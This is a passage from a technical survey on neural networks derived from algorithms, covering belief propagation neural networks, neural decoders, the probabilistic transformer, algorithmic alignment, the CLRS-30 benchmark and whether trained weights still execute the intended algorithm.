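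At a fixed point, the beliefs also provide an estimate of $Z$, called the Bethe approximation after the physicist Hans Bethe:

$$\ln Z\approx\sum_a\sum_{\mathbf{x}_a}b_a\ln f_a-\sum_a\sum_{\mathbf{x}_a}b_a\ln b_a+\sum_i(d_i-1)\sum_{x_i}b_i\ln b_i .$$

Here $b_a$ is the belief about the combinations that factor $a$ scores, $b_i$ is the belief about variable $i$, and $d_i$ is the number of factors that variable $i$ belongs to. The first term is the average log score. The second adds up the uncertainty at each factor. This counts the uncertainty about variable $i$ a total of $d_i$ times, so the third term removes the extra copies. The formula is exact on trees. For the triangle, it gives $Z = 0.57$, but the true value is 0.76. Nicholas Ruozzi proved that the formula never overestimates $Z$ when the variables are binary and the factors favour agreement.

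A good estimate of $Z$ can be used to estimate probabilities. To find the probability that A is in its second state, one can fix A in each of its two states, estimate $Z$ each time, and compare the results.

### Belief propagation neural networks

Engineers often stop belief propagation from oscillating by damping it, so that each message moves only part of the way to its new value. Suppose $m_{\text{old}}$ is the logarithm of a factor's previous message and $\tilde m$ is the logarithm of the message that belief propagation would send next. The damped message is

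$$m_{\text{new}}=\tilde m+\alpha\,(m_{\text{old}}-\tilde m),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, replaced the multiplication by $\alpha$ with a learned operator $H$:

$$m_{\text{new}}=\tilde m+H(m_{\text{old}}-\tilde m).$$

In this layer, called BPNN-D, $H$ takes in the changes to all the factors' messages at once and can be a large network. Everything else, including the sums over the factors' tables, is unchanged.

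At a fixed point of the network, $m_{\text{new}}=m_{\text{old}}$, so the difference $d=m_{\text{old}}-\tilde m$ satisfies $d=H(d)$. If zero is the only input that $H$ leaves unchanged, then $d=0$, and the messages are also a fixed point of belief propagation. Conversely, every fixed point of belief propagation has $d=0$, and is therefore a fixed point of the network if $H(0)=0$. Under these conditions, the network and belief propagation have exactly the same fixed points, whatever the network's weights are.

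A designer can build this condition in by setting $H(x)=x+G(x)-G(0)$, where $G$ is any invertible network. Then $H(x)=x$ requires $G(x)=G(0)$, which happens only at $x=0$. Therefore, at a fixed point, the network's Bethe estimate is exact on trees and never too high when the variables are binary and the factors favour agreement. This guarantee holds however training went, so it is a better kind of evidence for premise 2 than the theorem of Ablin and colleagues about LISTA, which applies only to networks that already solve the original problem for all inputs.

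But the theorem only identifies the messages' fixed points, and the messages may never reach one. Kuck and colleagues also state that BPNN-D converges on any tree within a number of iterations equal to the tree's height, but this is false for some of the weights they allow. If $G$ returns its input unchanged, then $H(x)=2x$, which meets the condition. With these weights and a uniform starting message, the belief in A's second state in the two-variable example is 0.05 after one step and below 0.001 after two, but the correct value is 0.77. The proof assumes that the messages at the leaves of the tree stop changing after the first iteration, but the layer also uses each previous message as an input. Training is unlikely to produce such weights, since the answers would be very inaccurate.

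A user can also check convergence directly, without interpreting $H$, by applying one ordinary step of belief propagation to the network's final messages. If the messages don't change, they are at a fixed point.

Such a check would not detect all of $H$'s influence, because $H$ can affect which fixed point the messages reach when a graph with loops has several. The theorem does not rank these fixed points. It also takes the factors as given, so it does not rule out learned factors that misrepresent the evidence.

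### Results on magnets, communities and logic

Kuck and colleagues first tested BPNN-D on Ising models, which physicists use to describe magnets. Each model was a 10 by 10 grid of binary variables, with a bias on each variable and links that make neighbours more likely to take the same value. An exact algorithm can still compute $Z$ at this size. They trained BPNN-D on 50 random grids and tested it on 50 others.

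BPNN-D converged on all 50 test grids, while ordinary belief propagation failed to converge within 200 iterations on six. The median speed-up was 1.7 times. On the 44 grids where both converged, the typical error in $\ln Z$ was 0.97 for BPNN-D and 7.20 for belief propagation. An error of 7.20 means the estimate of $Z$ is wrong by a factor of about 1,300.

Much of this gain must have come from reaching different fixed points. On ten of the 44 grids, BPNN-D's lower bound on $\ln Z$ was higher than belief propagation's by between 3 and 22, while belief propagation's was never more than 1.7 higher on any grid. Since both methods have the same fixed points, the learned operator must have led the messages to better ones. Training rewarded this useful behavior, which is direct evidence that a trained operator can determine which answer is reached among those the theorem doesn't distinguish.

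Kuck and colleagues next tested a looser design on grids of 14 by 14 and with stronger biases and links. This network had ten layers with separate weights, and small networks within it modified the messages themselves. It performed about as well as a standard graph neural network on grids like those in training, and much better on the larger and less familiar ones. This is the best evidence that the approach generalises, but the fixed-point theorems don't cover this version.

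An optional final layer, BPNN-B, replaces the Bethe formula with two small networks. They take the formula's terms at every layer as input, and training fits their output to the true $\ln Z$. The layer can be initialized to match the Bethe formula, but after training the result need not be a lower bound or exact on trees, and the messages need not have converged. Renumbering the variables or factors still leaves the result unchanged, whatever the weights.

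That symmetry and the rule against double counting both reduced the error when Kuck and colleagues tested them on graphs of 15 nodes divided into two communities. Belief propagation had a typical error of 11.14 in $\ln Z$, a graph neural network had 7.93, and the full design had 4.15. Removing part of the symmetry raised the error to 5.63. Also dropping the rule against double counting, so that nodes could send messages back to where they came from, raised it to 8.43, worse than the graph neural network.

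They also used BPNN-B to count the solutions of logical formulas. Each clause becomes a factor that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, so $Z$ is the number of solutions. Belief propagation usually fails to converge on these problems. On one family of 105 problems, the network's typical error was 0.30 in the logarithm of the count, compared with 2.5 for F2, a fast approximate counter. The network was also 2.2 times faster than F2 on an ordinary processor and 248 times faster when it ran many problems at once on a graphics chip.

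These speed-ups are less impressive given that DSharp, the exact counter that supplied the correct answers, needed at most 0.8 seconds for 70% of the problems in this family. On a harder family derived from software and hardware checks, the network's error rose to 4.24, and F2, on the problems it finished, was more accurate.

### Learning the messages themselves

BPNN-D does not change the fixed points of belief propagation, but most other designs do. In 2014 John Hershey, Jonathan Le Roux and Felix Weninger proposed unrolling message-passing algorithms into layers and giving each layer its own parameters. Radio engineers use the same idea to decode signals. The sender adds extra bits so that certain groups of bits contain an even number of ones. Each of these constraints, called a parity check, becomes a factor, and belief propagation estimates each bit from the noisy signal.

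In the decoders that Adiga, Xiao and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Belief Propagation Decoders*, the parity checks use the standard formula, while training sets weights on the messages that each bit combines:

$$v_{l\to m}=w_l\lambda_l+\sum_{m'\neq m}w_{m'}\,p_{m'\to l}.$$

Here $\lambda_l$ is the evidence about bit $l$ from the received signal, and $p_{m'\to l}$ is the message from check $m'$, both as log-odds. When every weight is 1, this is belief propagation. A lower weight discounts a message that may repeat evidence already counted, because of a loop.

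An inspector can read these weights one at a time, but cannot read $H$ that way. The weights can also make belief propagation's correct answers wrong. In the two-variable example, a weight of 2 on the link's message squares it to (0.01, 0.64) and raises the belief from 0.77 to 0.96. Adiga and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse a decoder's error rate can be on new signals than on its training signals. The limit grows in proportion to the number of iterations and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. It applies only to the decoded bits, so it doesn't establish whether the messages inside the decoder are still sensible log-odds.

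*Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs* (Garcia Satorras and Welling, 2021) goes further by running a graph neural network alongside belief propagation. After each step, the network multiplies every message from a factor by a single positive number, then adds a list of positive numbers to it. The multiplication alone has no effect, because the algorithm rescales its messages anyway. The addition does change the message, and can outweigh the original if it is large enough. Training penalizes the size of the addition to keep the network close to belief propagation.

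They tested this on Ising models with 16 variables. In some versions they added weak interactions between all pairs of variables but left them out of the factor graph, so the graph described the system incorrectly. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true probabilities, which is zero when they match.

| Method | Correct graph | Moderate omissions | Large omissions |
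|---|---|---|---|
| Damped belief propagation | 0.0055 | 0.1318 | 0.1961 |
| Belief propagation with learned corrections | 0.0091 | 0.1057 | 0.1697 |
| Graph neural network alone | 0.0141 | 0.1170 | 0.1659 |

When the graph was correct, the learned corrections gave worse results than simple damping. They helped when the graph was wrong, but when it was badly wrong, the neural network did slightly better without belief propagation. Similarly, in decoding, the hybrid nearly matched the standard decoder on the type of noise the standard decoder was designed for, and beat it when random bursts of interference were added.

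A more recent design, *Equivariant Neural Belief Propagation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026), replaces the factor's calculation entirely. It estimates positions in space, such as those of the atoms in a molecule. Each message is a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, so it can represent an atom that is probably in one of several places. Variables multiply messages, as usual, and then simplify the resulting mixture. The sum inside each factor becomes an integral that is generally impossible to compute, so a trained network estimates the outgoing message.

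When each method could propose ten shapes per molecule, this network found 92.5% of the known shapes in a standard collection of small molecules, taking 0.45 seconds per molecule. The best earlier method in the comparison found 86.8% and took 8.5 seconds. Cheng and colleagues proved that rotating a molecule rotates the beliefs with it, whatever the weights are, but they have no general proof that belief propagation converges on graphs with loops. As with DeepSIC, the design ensures that each message is a proper probability distribution, but not necessarily the correct one.

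### A transformer derived from inference

The networks described so far start from a hand-written factor graph. Nobody has one for ordinary language, but one can fix the graph's layout and learn the scores. *Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) does this, and the resulting network is much like a transformer.

In their graph, each word $i$ has a hidden label $Z_i$ and a hidden pointer $H_i$ to the word it depends on grammatically, as an adjective depends on its noun. One kind of factor scores how well a label suits a word. Another gives a score $T_{ab}$ to labels $a$ and $b$ when a word with label $a$ points to a word with label $b$. To estimate the labels and pointers, Wu and Tu use mean-field inference, a relative of belief propagation that treats the variables as independent and repeatedly updates each one from the current beliefs about the others. The update for a pointer is

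$$Q(H_i=j)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{a,b}Q_i(a)\,Q_j(b)\,T_{ab}\Big),$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the current belief that word $i$ has label $a$.

If $T$ is the product of two smaller matrices, $UV^\top$, the exponent compares a vector for word $i$ with a vector for word $j$. These vectors are the query and key of a transformer's attention, and normalising over $j$ is the softmax. Each word's label then updates using the labels of the words it probably points to, just as attention mixes in information from relevant words. Giving each word several pointers produces several attention heads.

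Premise 1 therefore holds, but the prescribed procedure, mean-field inference, is cruder than belief propagation. A node's message to a neighbor includes what that neighbor sent it, so evidence is double counted even on trees. Suppose A has a prior of (0.7, 0.3) and one link to an unobserved B, which scores agreement 0.9 and disagreement 0.1. Belief propagation correctly returns 0.70 for A's first state, while mean-field inference settles at 0.92.

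Wu and Tu compared their network with ordinary transformers on datasets of about 10,000 to 60,000 sentences. For most tasks, the best version of their network had between a fifth and a half as many parameters as the transformer.

| Task | Transformer | Probabilistic transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing hidden words, Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Guessing hidden words, BLLIP (perplexity, lower is better) | 101.9 | 123.2 |
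| Tagging parts of speech, Penn Treebank (% correct) | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Finding names (F1 score) | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Rating sentiment on five levels (% correct) | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Unfamiliar sentence structures (% correct) | 82.1 | 84.6 |

The network did worst at guessing hidden words, the task closest to how language models train. In preliminary tests on larger datasets it fell well behind. Wu and Tu think this may be because it lacks the small network that follows attention in a transformer. The learned pointers also agreed only partly with human judgements of grammar. The network performs mean-field updates whatever its weights are, but the meaning of its variables depends on training and may differ from the one in the diagram, so $H_i$ is not necessarily a grammatical pointer.

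Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling*, extend the design to forecasting and describe every layer as a posterior update. They present the transformer as mathematically equivalent to mean-field inference. Wu and Tu were more careful. Their network uses the same matrix for keys and values, and they warn that requiring this of an ordinary transformer may reduce its performance. An ordinary transformer therefore has freedom that the factor graph does not describe. *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) hypothesizes that ordinary transformers already combine belief propagation with a method for estimating unknown parameters, but it does not prescribe how to build a network.

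### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Coppola makes the boldest claim about transformers, that they are Bayesian networks "by architecture, for any weights". The paper's several theorems, verified with the proof checker Lean, differ greatly in how much they help an inspector.

The most concrete one constructs the weights explicitly. Each node of a graph becomes a token with eight numbers, which include its current belief and the positions of itself and a neighbour. Two attention heads find the node's neighbours by matching positions and copy their beliefs. The next part of the layer combines the two beliefs $m_0$ and $m_1$ by adding their log-odds:

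$$\frac{m_0m_1}{m_0m_1+(1-m_0)(1-m_1)} .$$

One layer performs one round of this update, and enough rounds cover a whole tree.

As the paper writes it, this update is narrower than general belief propagation because it doesn't sum over a factor's table. In the two-variable example, the belief that A is in its second state starts at 0.3, and observing B sets the belief that B is in its second state to 1. The formula combines 0.3 and 1 to give 1, but the correct answer is 0.77. It gives 0.77 if the second input is 0.89, which is the second entry of the link's message (0.1, 0.8) after rescaling the message to sum to 1. Some other calculation must first turn the observation of B into that message.

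Another theorem applies to sigmoid transformers with any weights, but only by defining a factor graph to match whatever the transformer computes. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" and argues that its content lies in recognising that the transformer's computation and belief propagation on that graph are the same. The theorem doesn't help premise 2, because if every sigmoid transformer counts as performing belief propagation on some graph, then so does one with an inner optimiser.

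A uniqueness theorem comes closer to what an inspector needs. It shows that if a transformer of the specified form computes exact posteriors for all inputs, it must have the constructed weights. Like the theorem of Ablin and colleagues, it lets an inspector infer the procedure from perfect results. But trained networks are only approximately right, and the theorem puts no limit on how far the weights of an almost perfect network can differ from the constructed ones.

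Coppola also trained a transformer of about 5,000 parameters from random weights on 18,000 two-variable graphs. Its average error on new graphs was 0.00075. This shows that training can find weights that give the right answers, but the problem was very easy, because each graph had a single factor with four scores, and each probability was the sum of two scores divided by the sum of all four. The network also used a different activation function from the one in the theorems, and Coppola concedes that the trained network's internal values need not correspond to those of belief propagation.

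Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. They generated sequences of 16 symbols from a tree, in which one root symbol produces two others, each of those produces two more, and so on for four generations. They trained ordinary four-layer transformers to infer the root. Belief propagation solves this problem exactly, so they could compare the transformers with it in detail.

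The transformers came close to belief propagation's probabilities as well as its best guesses, although in the ambiguous cases the training data never included those probabilities. They also made the same kind of mistakes. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained some transformers on sequences without the longest-range patterns and tested them on sequences that had them. These transformers were as accurate as belief propagation that wrongly assumed the patterns were absent, even though a better method existed for the test sequences.

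The attention patterns also resembled the tree, with successive layers linking symbols over longer distances. Garnier-Brun and colleagues worked out how a transformer of this size could run belief propagation and found the trained networks compatible with that implementation. They call the implementation plausible, which is a weaker claim than saying that the trained weights carry it out.

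## Algorithmic alignment and networks trained to execute algorithms

Neural algorithmic reasoners, the third family, usually keep only their algorithm's layout, while unrolled networks and belief propagation networks keep at least some of its formulas. An engineer builds a network whose parts could each carry out one step of an algorithm, and training determines what the parts compute. Researchers have trained such networks to sort lists, search graphs and find shortest routes. The theory of algorithmic alignment explains why a suitable layout lets a network learn from fewer examples. It does not guarantee that the trained network runs the algorithm, though it is easily misread that way.

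### Bellman–Ford as message passing

The standard example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every node of a graph. It starts with a distance of zero at the source and infinity everywhere else, and then repeats

$$d(v)\leftarrow\min\Big(d(v),\ \min_{u\in N(v)}\big[d(u)+w(u,v)\big]\Big),$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $w(u,v)$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. After $k$ steps, $d(v)$ is the length of the shortest route that uses at most $k$ edges.

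Suppose four towns are connected by roads S–A of length 4, S–B of length 1, A–B of length 2 and A–C of length 1, and S is the source.

| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After step 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| After step 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

In the second step, A's distance drops to 3 because the route through B costs 1 + 2. C gets its first finite value, 4 + 1 = 5, but this uses A's old distance. The third step corrects C's distance to 4, and after that no distances change.

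One step of a graph neural network has the same layout:

$$h_v\leftarrow f_r\Big(h_v,\ \bigoplus_{u\in N(v)}f_m(h_u,h_v,w(u,v))\Big).$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector at node $v$, $f_m$ computes a message, $\bigoplus$ combines the messages and $f_r$ updates the node. The network runs Bellman–Ford if $f_m$ adds the neighbour's distance to the edge length, $\bigoplus$ takes the smallest message and $f_r$ keeps the smaller of that message and the old distance. The designer supplies the loop that applies the same calculation at every node, so training has to find only an addition and a comparison.

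A multilayer perceptron that takes all the road lengths as one list and returns a distance has no such loop. For C, it would have to compute the smaller of $w(S,A)+w(A,C)$ and $w(S,B)+w(A,B)+w(A,C)$. It does not need to list every route that visits no town twice (there are 109,601 between two towns when ten towns are all directly connected), because it could run the algorithm's steps in successive layers. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, proved that generic networks can do this with roughly as much computation as the algorithm's own operations. But the perceptron would have to learn the whole loop from examples, and learn the same addition and comparison separately for each road and each step.

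### The definition and the theorem

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, quantify this difference. They start from sample complexity, $C_{\mathcal A}(f,\epsilon,\delta)$, the smallest number of examples a training method $\mathcal A$ needs to learn the function $f$ to within $\epsilon$ on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the examples.

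Let $\mathcal N$ be a network with $n$ modules $\mathcal N_1,\dots,\mathcal N_n$, and let $g$ be the function it should learn. The functions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ generate $g$ if the network computes $g$ once each $f_i$ takes the place of $\mathcal N_i$. The network $(M,\epsilon,\delta)$-algorithmically aligns with $g$ if such functions exist and there are training methods $\mathcal A_i$ for the modules with

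$$n\cdot\max_i C_{\mathcal A_i}(f_i,\epsilon,\delta)\le M .$$

A small $M$ means good alignment. For example, if a network has three modules and the hardest subroutine takes 500 examples to learn, $M$ is 1,500. A perceptron counts as a single module, so if the whole loop takes 50,000 examples to learn, $M$ is 50,000. Because the formula uses the hardest subroutine, one difficult module is enough to make the alignment poor.

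Xu and colleagues then proved that a network aligned at $M$ can learn $g$ from $M$ examples, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ growing by at most constant factors. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Small changes to the training inputs produce only small changes in the function that a module learns.
- The modules train one after another. Each receives the outputs of the earlier modules, together with labels that give the correct result of its own step.
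- No trained module magnifies an error in its input by more than a fixed factor.

The experiments fit the theory. In one task, a network had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures in a set. A perceptron got 9% of the test cases right. When the treasures were sorted by value, it got all of them right, because sorting removed the loop and left only a subtraction to learn.

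### What alignment leaves open

The definition requires only that suitable subroutines exist. Training may give the modules quite different functions that together produce the same answers, and the theorem's conclusion concerns only those answers. The modules do learn the intended steps in the theorem's setting, because its second assumption provides labels for each step. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are not available in practice, and they leave ordinary training, which scores only the final answer, to future work.

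In one of their experiments, they trained graph neural networks on a game that amounts to finding a shortest path with unknown costs. Bellman–Ford needs seven iterations for it, but a network with four was right 94% of the time, compared with 95% for a network with seven. They attribute this to the network also aligning with a faster version of Bellman–Ford. If so, one design can align with several algorithms for the same function, and high accuracy does not reveal which of them training found, if any.

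Networks can also align well with algorithms that search. Xu and colleagues designed a network around exhaustive search to decide whether any subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero, and it reached 98% accuracy. So a network's alignment with an algorithm is not, by itself, evidence that it has no inner optimiser.

The alignment theorem is also limited to inputs from the training distribution, whereas Bellman–Ford works on graphs of any size. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) note in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* that such analyses offer little insight into larger or differently structured graphs.

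### Encode, process, decode

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) proposes using networks of this sort where classical algorithms fit real problems badly. Its example is a 1955 study of bottlenecks in railway networks, which described each stretch of track by a single number for its capacity. By the study's own account, estimating these capacities was largely a matter of judgement. An algorithm can solve such a problem perfectly and still give a useless answer, because the numbers leave out too much about the real railway.

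Their alternative has three parts. An encoder $f$ turns the input into vectors, a processor $P$ updates the vectors once for each step of the algorithm, and a decoder $g$ reads off the answer. All three first train on artificial problems $\bar x$, for which the algorithm $A$ cheaply supplies the correct answers, until

$$g(P(f(\bar x)))\approx A(\bar x).$$

The engineer then freezes the processor's weights, replaces the encoder and decoder with new ones for raw data, such as live traffic reports, and trains only these new parts on the real task. Because the processor works on long vectors, the encoder no longer has to reduce the data to one number per road.

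This second stage weakens the case for premise 2, that the trained network still carries out the prescribed procedure. Freezing the processor preserves its weights, but nothing ensures that the new encoder's vectors resemble those the processor was trained on. If a vector that corresponds to no possible road length improved the travel-time forecasts, training would push the encoder to produce it. An inspector who had verified the processor on artificial graphs would therefore have to check it again on the vectors it receives in use. The same problem would arise with a general predictor, because most of its evidence would be text.

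### Hints and the CLRS-30 benchmark

Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort all produce the same sorted list from a given input. Training a network only on inputs and outputs therefore gives it no information about which algorithm to follow. Hints, which are records of the algorithm's intermediate states, provide that information.

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by sorting the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1. Insertion sort passes through 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and ends with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. At each step, the hints record the current order, the item the algorithm is inserting and where it goes. The decoder must predict these hints after every processor step, and the training loss adds the hint errors to the error in the final output. Numerical hints use squared error. Hints that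 choose one option from several, such as a position in the list, use cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right option a low probability.

The predicted hints also become part of the next step's input. During training, the true hint replaces the prediction half the time, so an early mistake does not ruin the rest of the run. During testing, the network has only its own predictions, although the benchmark still supplies the number of steps.

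The hints do not follow the textbook algorithms exactly. Insertion sort normally moves an item back one place at a time, but a graph neural network can compare all the places at once, so the benchmark leaves out the intermediate moves. Even a network that matches every hint therefore imitates a parallel version of the algorithm. The hint loss only requires that the decoder can read the hint from the vectors. The same vectors can hold other information, and the final answer may depend on that instead.

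The benchmark, CLRS-30, covers 30 algorithms from a standard textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. Veličković and colleagues began with 94 candidates and dropped, among others, those for NP-hard problems, for which no efficient exact algorithm is known. Networks train on 1,000 examples per algorithm, each with 16 items, and are tested on examples with 64. An algorithm that works on 16 items works equally well on 64, so the drop in a network's score roughly measures how far it is from having learned the algorithm. One of the first designs tested scored above 90% on nearly every task with 16 items but averaged only 45% with 64, where the best average for any design was 51%.

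### Higher scores without hints

Those scores are now far out of date. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached an average of 96.64%. Its network keeps a vector for every pair of nodes and updates the vector for $(i,k)$ using each possible intermediate node $j$. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, has the same layout, but FloydNet learns how to combine the two halves of a route and uses all intermediate nodes at once. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reached 97.20% with a single network for all 30 tasks and no hints.

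This is good evidence for premise 4, that such networks can be capable enough to be useful, at least on textbook problems. It is weaker evidence for premise 2. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) reported that hints did not improve final answers for most of the algorithms, and Yu and colleagues later found that removing hints improved their results on most tasks. The best scores therefore come from networks trained without comparing their intermediate states with the algorithm's.

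Mohsenvand also explains why errors tend to grow with the size of the input. Because attention weights sum to one, the right candidate's share shrinks as the number of candidates grows. If its score is 5 higher than every other, it gets 91% of the weight among 16 candidates, 70% among 64 and only 3.5% among 4,096. In one experiment, networks had to pick the highest-priority item from a set. With a soft count of rivals, accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096. With a hard count, the same trained weights were at least 99.96% accurate, so the networks had learned the right comparisons and the errors came from the soft count.

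Small errors can also accumulate from step to step. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that networks can fit every hint on small graphs and still fail on larger ones. Restricting a network's states to discrete values has given perfect scores on larger inputs for several graph algorithms, according to *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026).

### When the algorithm is approximate or slow

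Computing a posterior generally has no efficient exact algorithm, unlike the problems in CLRS-30, so work on harder problems is a closer comparison for LawZero's predictor.

In *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, He and Vitercik (2025) trained networks to imitate approximation algorithms for NP-hard problems. One such problem is minimum vertex cover, the task of finding the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that touches every edge. The algorithm tracks each node's remaining weight, which starts at its full weight. For each uncovered edge, it divides each endpoint's remaining weight by that endpoint's number of uncovered edges, then subtracts the smaller result from both endpoints. Nodes with no remaining weight join the cover, and the process repeats until every edge is covered.

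Suppose nodes A, B and C lie in a row and have weights 3, 4 and 3. Edge A–B gets the smaller of 3/1 and 4/2, which is 2, and so does B–C. Subtracting these amounts from the nodes' weights leaves 1, 0 and 1, so B joins the cover. B touches both edges, and its weight of 4 is the minimum for any cover. The algorithm doesn't always find the minimum, because two linked nodes of equal weight reach zero together and it may include both when one would be enough. But the cover's total weight is never more than twice the minimum.

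The matching network has one set of nodes for the original graph's nodes and another for its edges. It combines messages to the edge nodes by taking their minimum, and messages back by summing them. He and Vitercik proved that some setting of the weights reproduces the algorithm exactly. They then added a second training target, the optimal solutions to small problems, and the trained network found better solutions than the algorithm. A network that gives better answers than its algorithm cannot be executing it faithfully, and the proof that the cost is at most twice the minimum no longer covers the network's choices.

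Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), in *KNARsack*, studied the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. A classical algorithm fills in a table of the best value for the first $i$ items and each capacity $c$:

$$T(i,c)=\max\big(T(i-1,c),\ T(i-1,c-w_i)+v_i\big),$$

where $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the item's weight and value. The two options are to leave the item out or to put it in. The table has a column for every possible capacity, so the method is practical only when the capacity is a fairly small number.

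Požgaj and colleagues trained one network to build the knapsack algorithm's table and another to read the solution from it. With up to 16 items and a capacity of up to 16, as in training, the pair found the exact solution in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for a network that predicted the answer directly. Every version failed on all the test problems with 64 items and a capacity of 64. The second network also generalised worse when its input included the items' values, which the algorithm doesn't need at that stage. The researchers attribute this to the network learning a shortcut instead of using the table. They removed the values from its input, which made it follow the algorithm more closely.

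### When low training loss implies Bellman–Ford

For Bellman–Ford, there is a much stronger result than alignment. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied graph neural networks that combine messages by taking the minimum. Their loss is

$$\text{average error}+\eta\,\|\theta\|_0 ,$$

where $\|\theta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero weights and $\eta$ is a small penalty for each. They proved that if this loss is close enough to its minimum on a particular set of small graphs, the network approximates $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford on every graph, whatever its size. The relative error is at most $R\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the distance from the minimum loss and $R$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set.

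The proof works by counting weights. Suppose the network has $L$ layers, and the small networks inside each have $m$ layers. Then Bellman–Ford needs $mL+mK+K$ nonzero weights, which comes to ten when all three numbers are two. Nerem and colleagues showed that no network can fit the training graphs with fewer. An additional nonzero weight would raise the loss by $\eta$, which is more than the theorem allows, so all the other weights must be zero. What remains simplifies to

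$$h_v\leftarrow\mu_k\min_{u\in N(v)}\big(h_u+\nu_k\,w(u,v)\big),$$

and the training graphs force the numbers $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ close to values that reproduce Bellman–Ford.

This is unusually good evidence for premise 2. The theorem of Ablin and colleagues about LISTA requires correct answers on all the inputs in a specified set, but here an inspector can calculate the loss on a few small graphs and compare it with a known minimum. A network that passes this test has no spare weights in which an inner optimiser could exist. Its intermediate values may still be in different units from the algorithm's. In the two-layer case, the first layer can multiply every distance by some number and the second can divide by it, so an inspector would have to allow for the scale.

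Ordinary training cannot minimise a count of weights directly, so the experiments penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. The trained network met the theorem's conditions. On graphs of 1,000 nodes its error was 0.0035, compared with 0.0183 for a network trained without the penalty. When each network ran three times to cover six steps, with each output fed into the next run, the error was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

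Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* that the theorem does not show that training will reach such a low loss. The theorem also depends on knowing the smallest number of weights that can solve the task. Wittig and colleagues extended the guarantee on larger graphs to other problems, including minimum spanning trees and knapsack. Their general method uses training examples close to every possible input and limits how quickly the network's output can change between them. This bounds the error of the answers for inputs of any size but does not determine the steps that produce them.

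Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues instead train a network on the individual instructions that a node follows, encoded in binary. A threshold turns every output back into exact zeros and ones. They prove that, with high probability, the trained network executes algorithms such as Bellman–Ford and depth-first search without error. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and limits the number of neighbours per node and the memory. Someone must also write out the algorithm's instructions in full before training starts.

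## Does the trained network still run the algorithm?

A theorem shows that low loss on a few small graphs can guarantee that a network runs Bellman–Ford, but few designs have such a theorem. For the rest, only experiments can test premise 2. Several groups have looked inside trained unrolled networks and neural algorithmic reasoners, and they often found that the layers no longer do what their designers intended, even when the answers are right.

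### Reading the design and reading the weights

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish two senses in which a network can be interpretable. A network has generic algorithmic interpretability if the same description fits it whatever its weights are. For example, every LISTA layer performs some kind of sparse-coding step before training, after training and with random weights. Specific algorithmic interpretability requires a description that depends on the values of the weights, so that an inspector can tell which algorithm this particular network runs.

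Premise 2 needs the specific kind. Coppola's "definitional" theorem, which covers sigmoid transformers with any weights, supplies only the generic kind.

Zhang and colleagues use "algorithmic alignment gap" to mean that a network's architecture matches an algorithm but its trained weights have no clear relation to the algorithm. A network that is well aligned in Xu and colleagues' sense can still have a large gap.

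To narrow the gap, Zhang and colleagues start training from weights $\Theta_0$ that carry out a known algorithm exactly, and add a penalty $\lambda\|\Theta-\Theta_0\|_2^2$ to keep the trained weights $\Theta$ close to $\Theta_0$. They tried this on images of textures, such as woven cloth or gravel, where a local pattern repeats. Their algorithm, the scattering transform, compares each part of the image with wavelets, which are small ripples of various sizes and directions. It keeps the strength of each match but not its exact position, repeats the comparison on the resulting maps, and averages over large areas. A final layer uses these averages to identify the texture.

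With very little training data, this network was more accurate than the fixed transform, the same network trained from random weights, and a competing method that kept the wavelets fixed and learned how to combine their outputs. On the least texture-like of the four image collections, the competing method became more accurate than this network as the training data grew. After training, the filters still looked like wavelets, and networks that moved less from $\Theta_0$ tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance.

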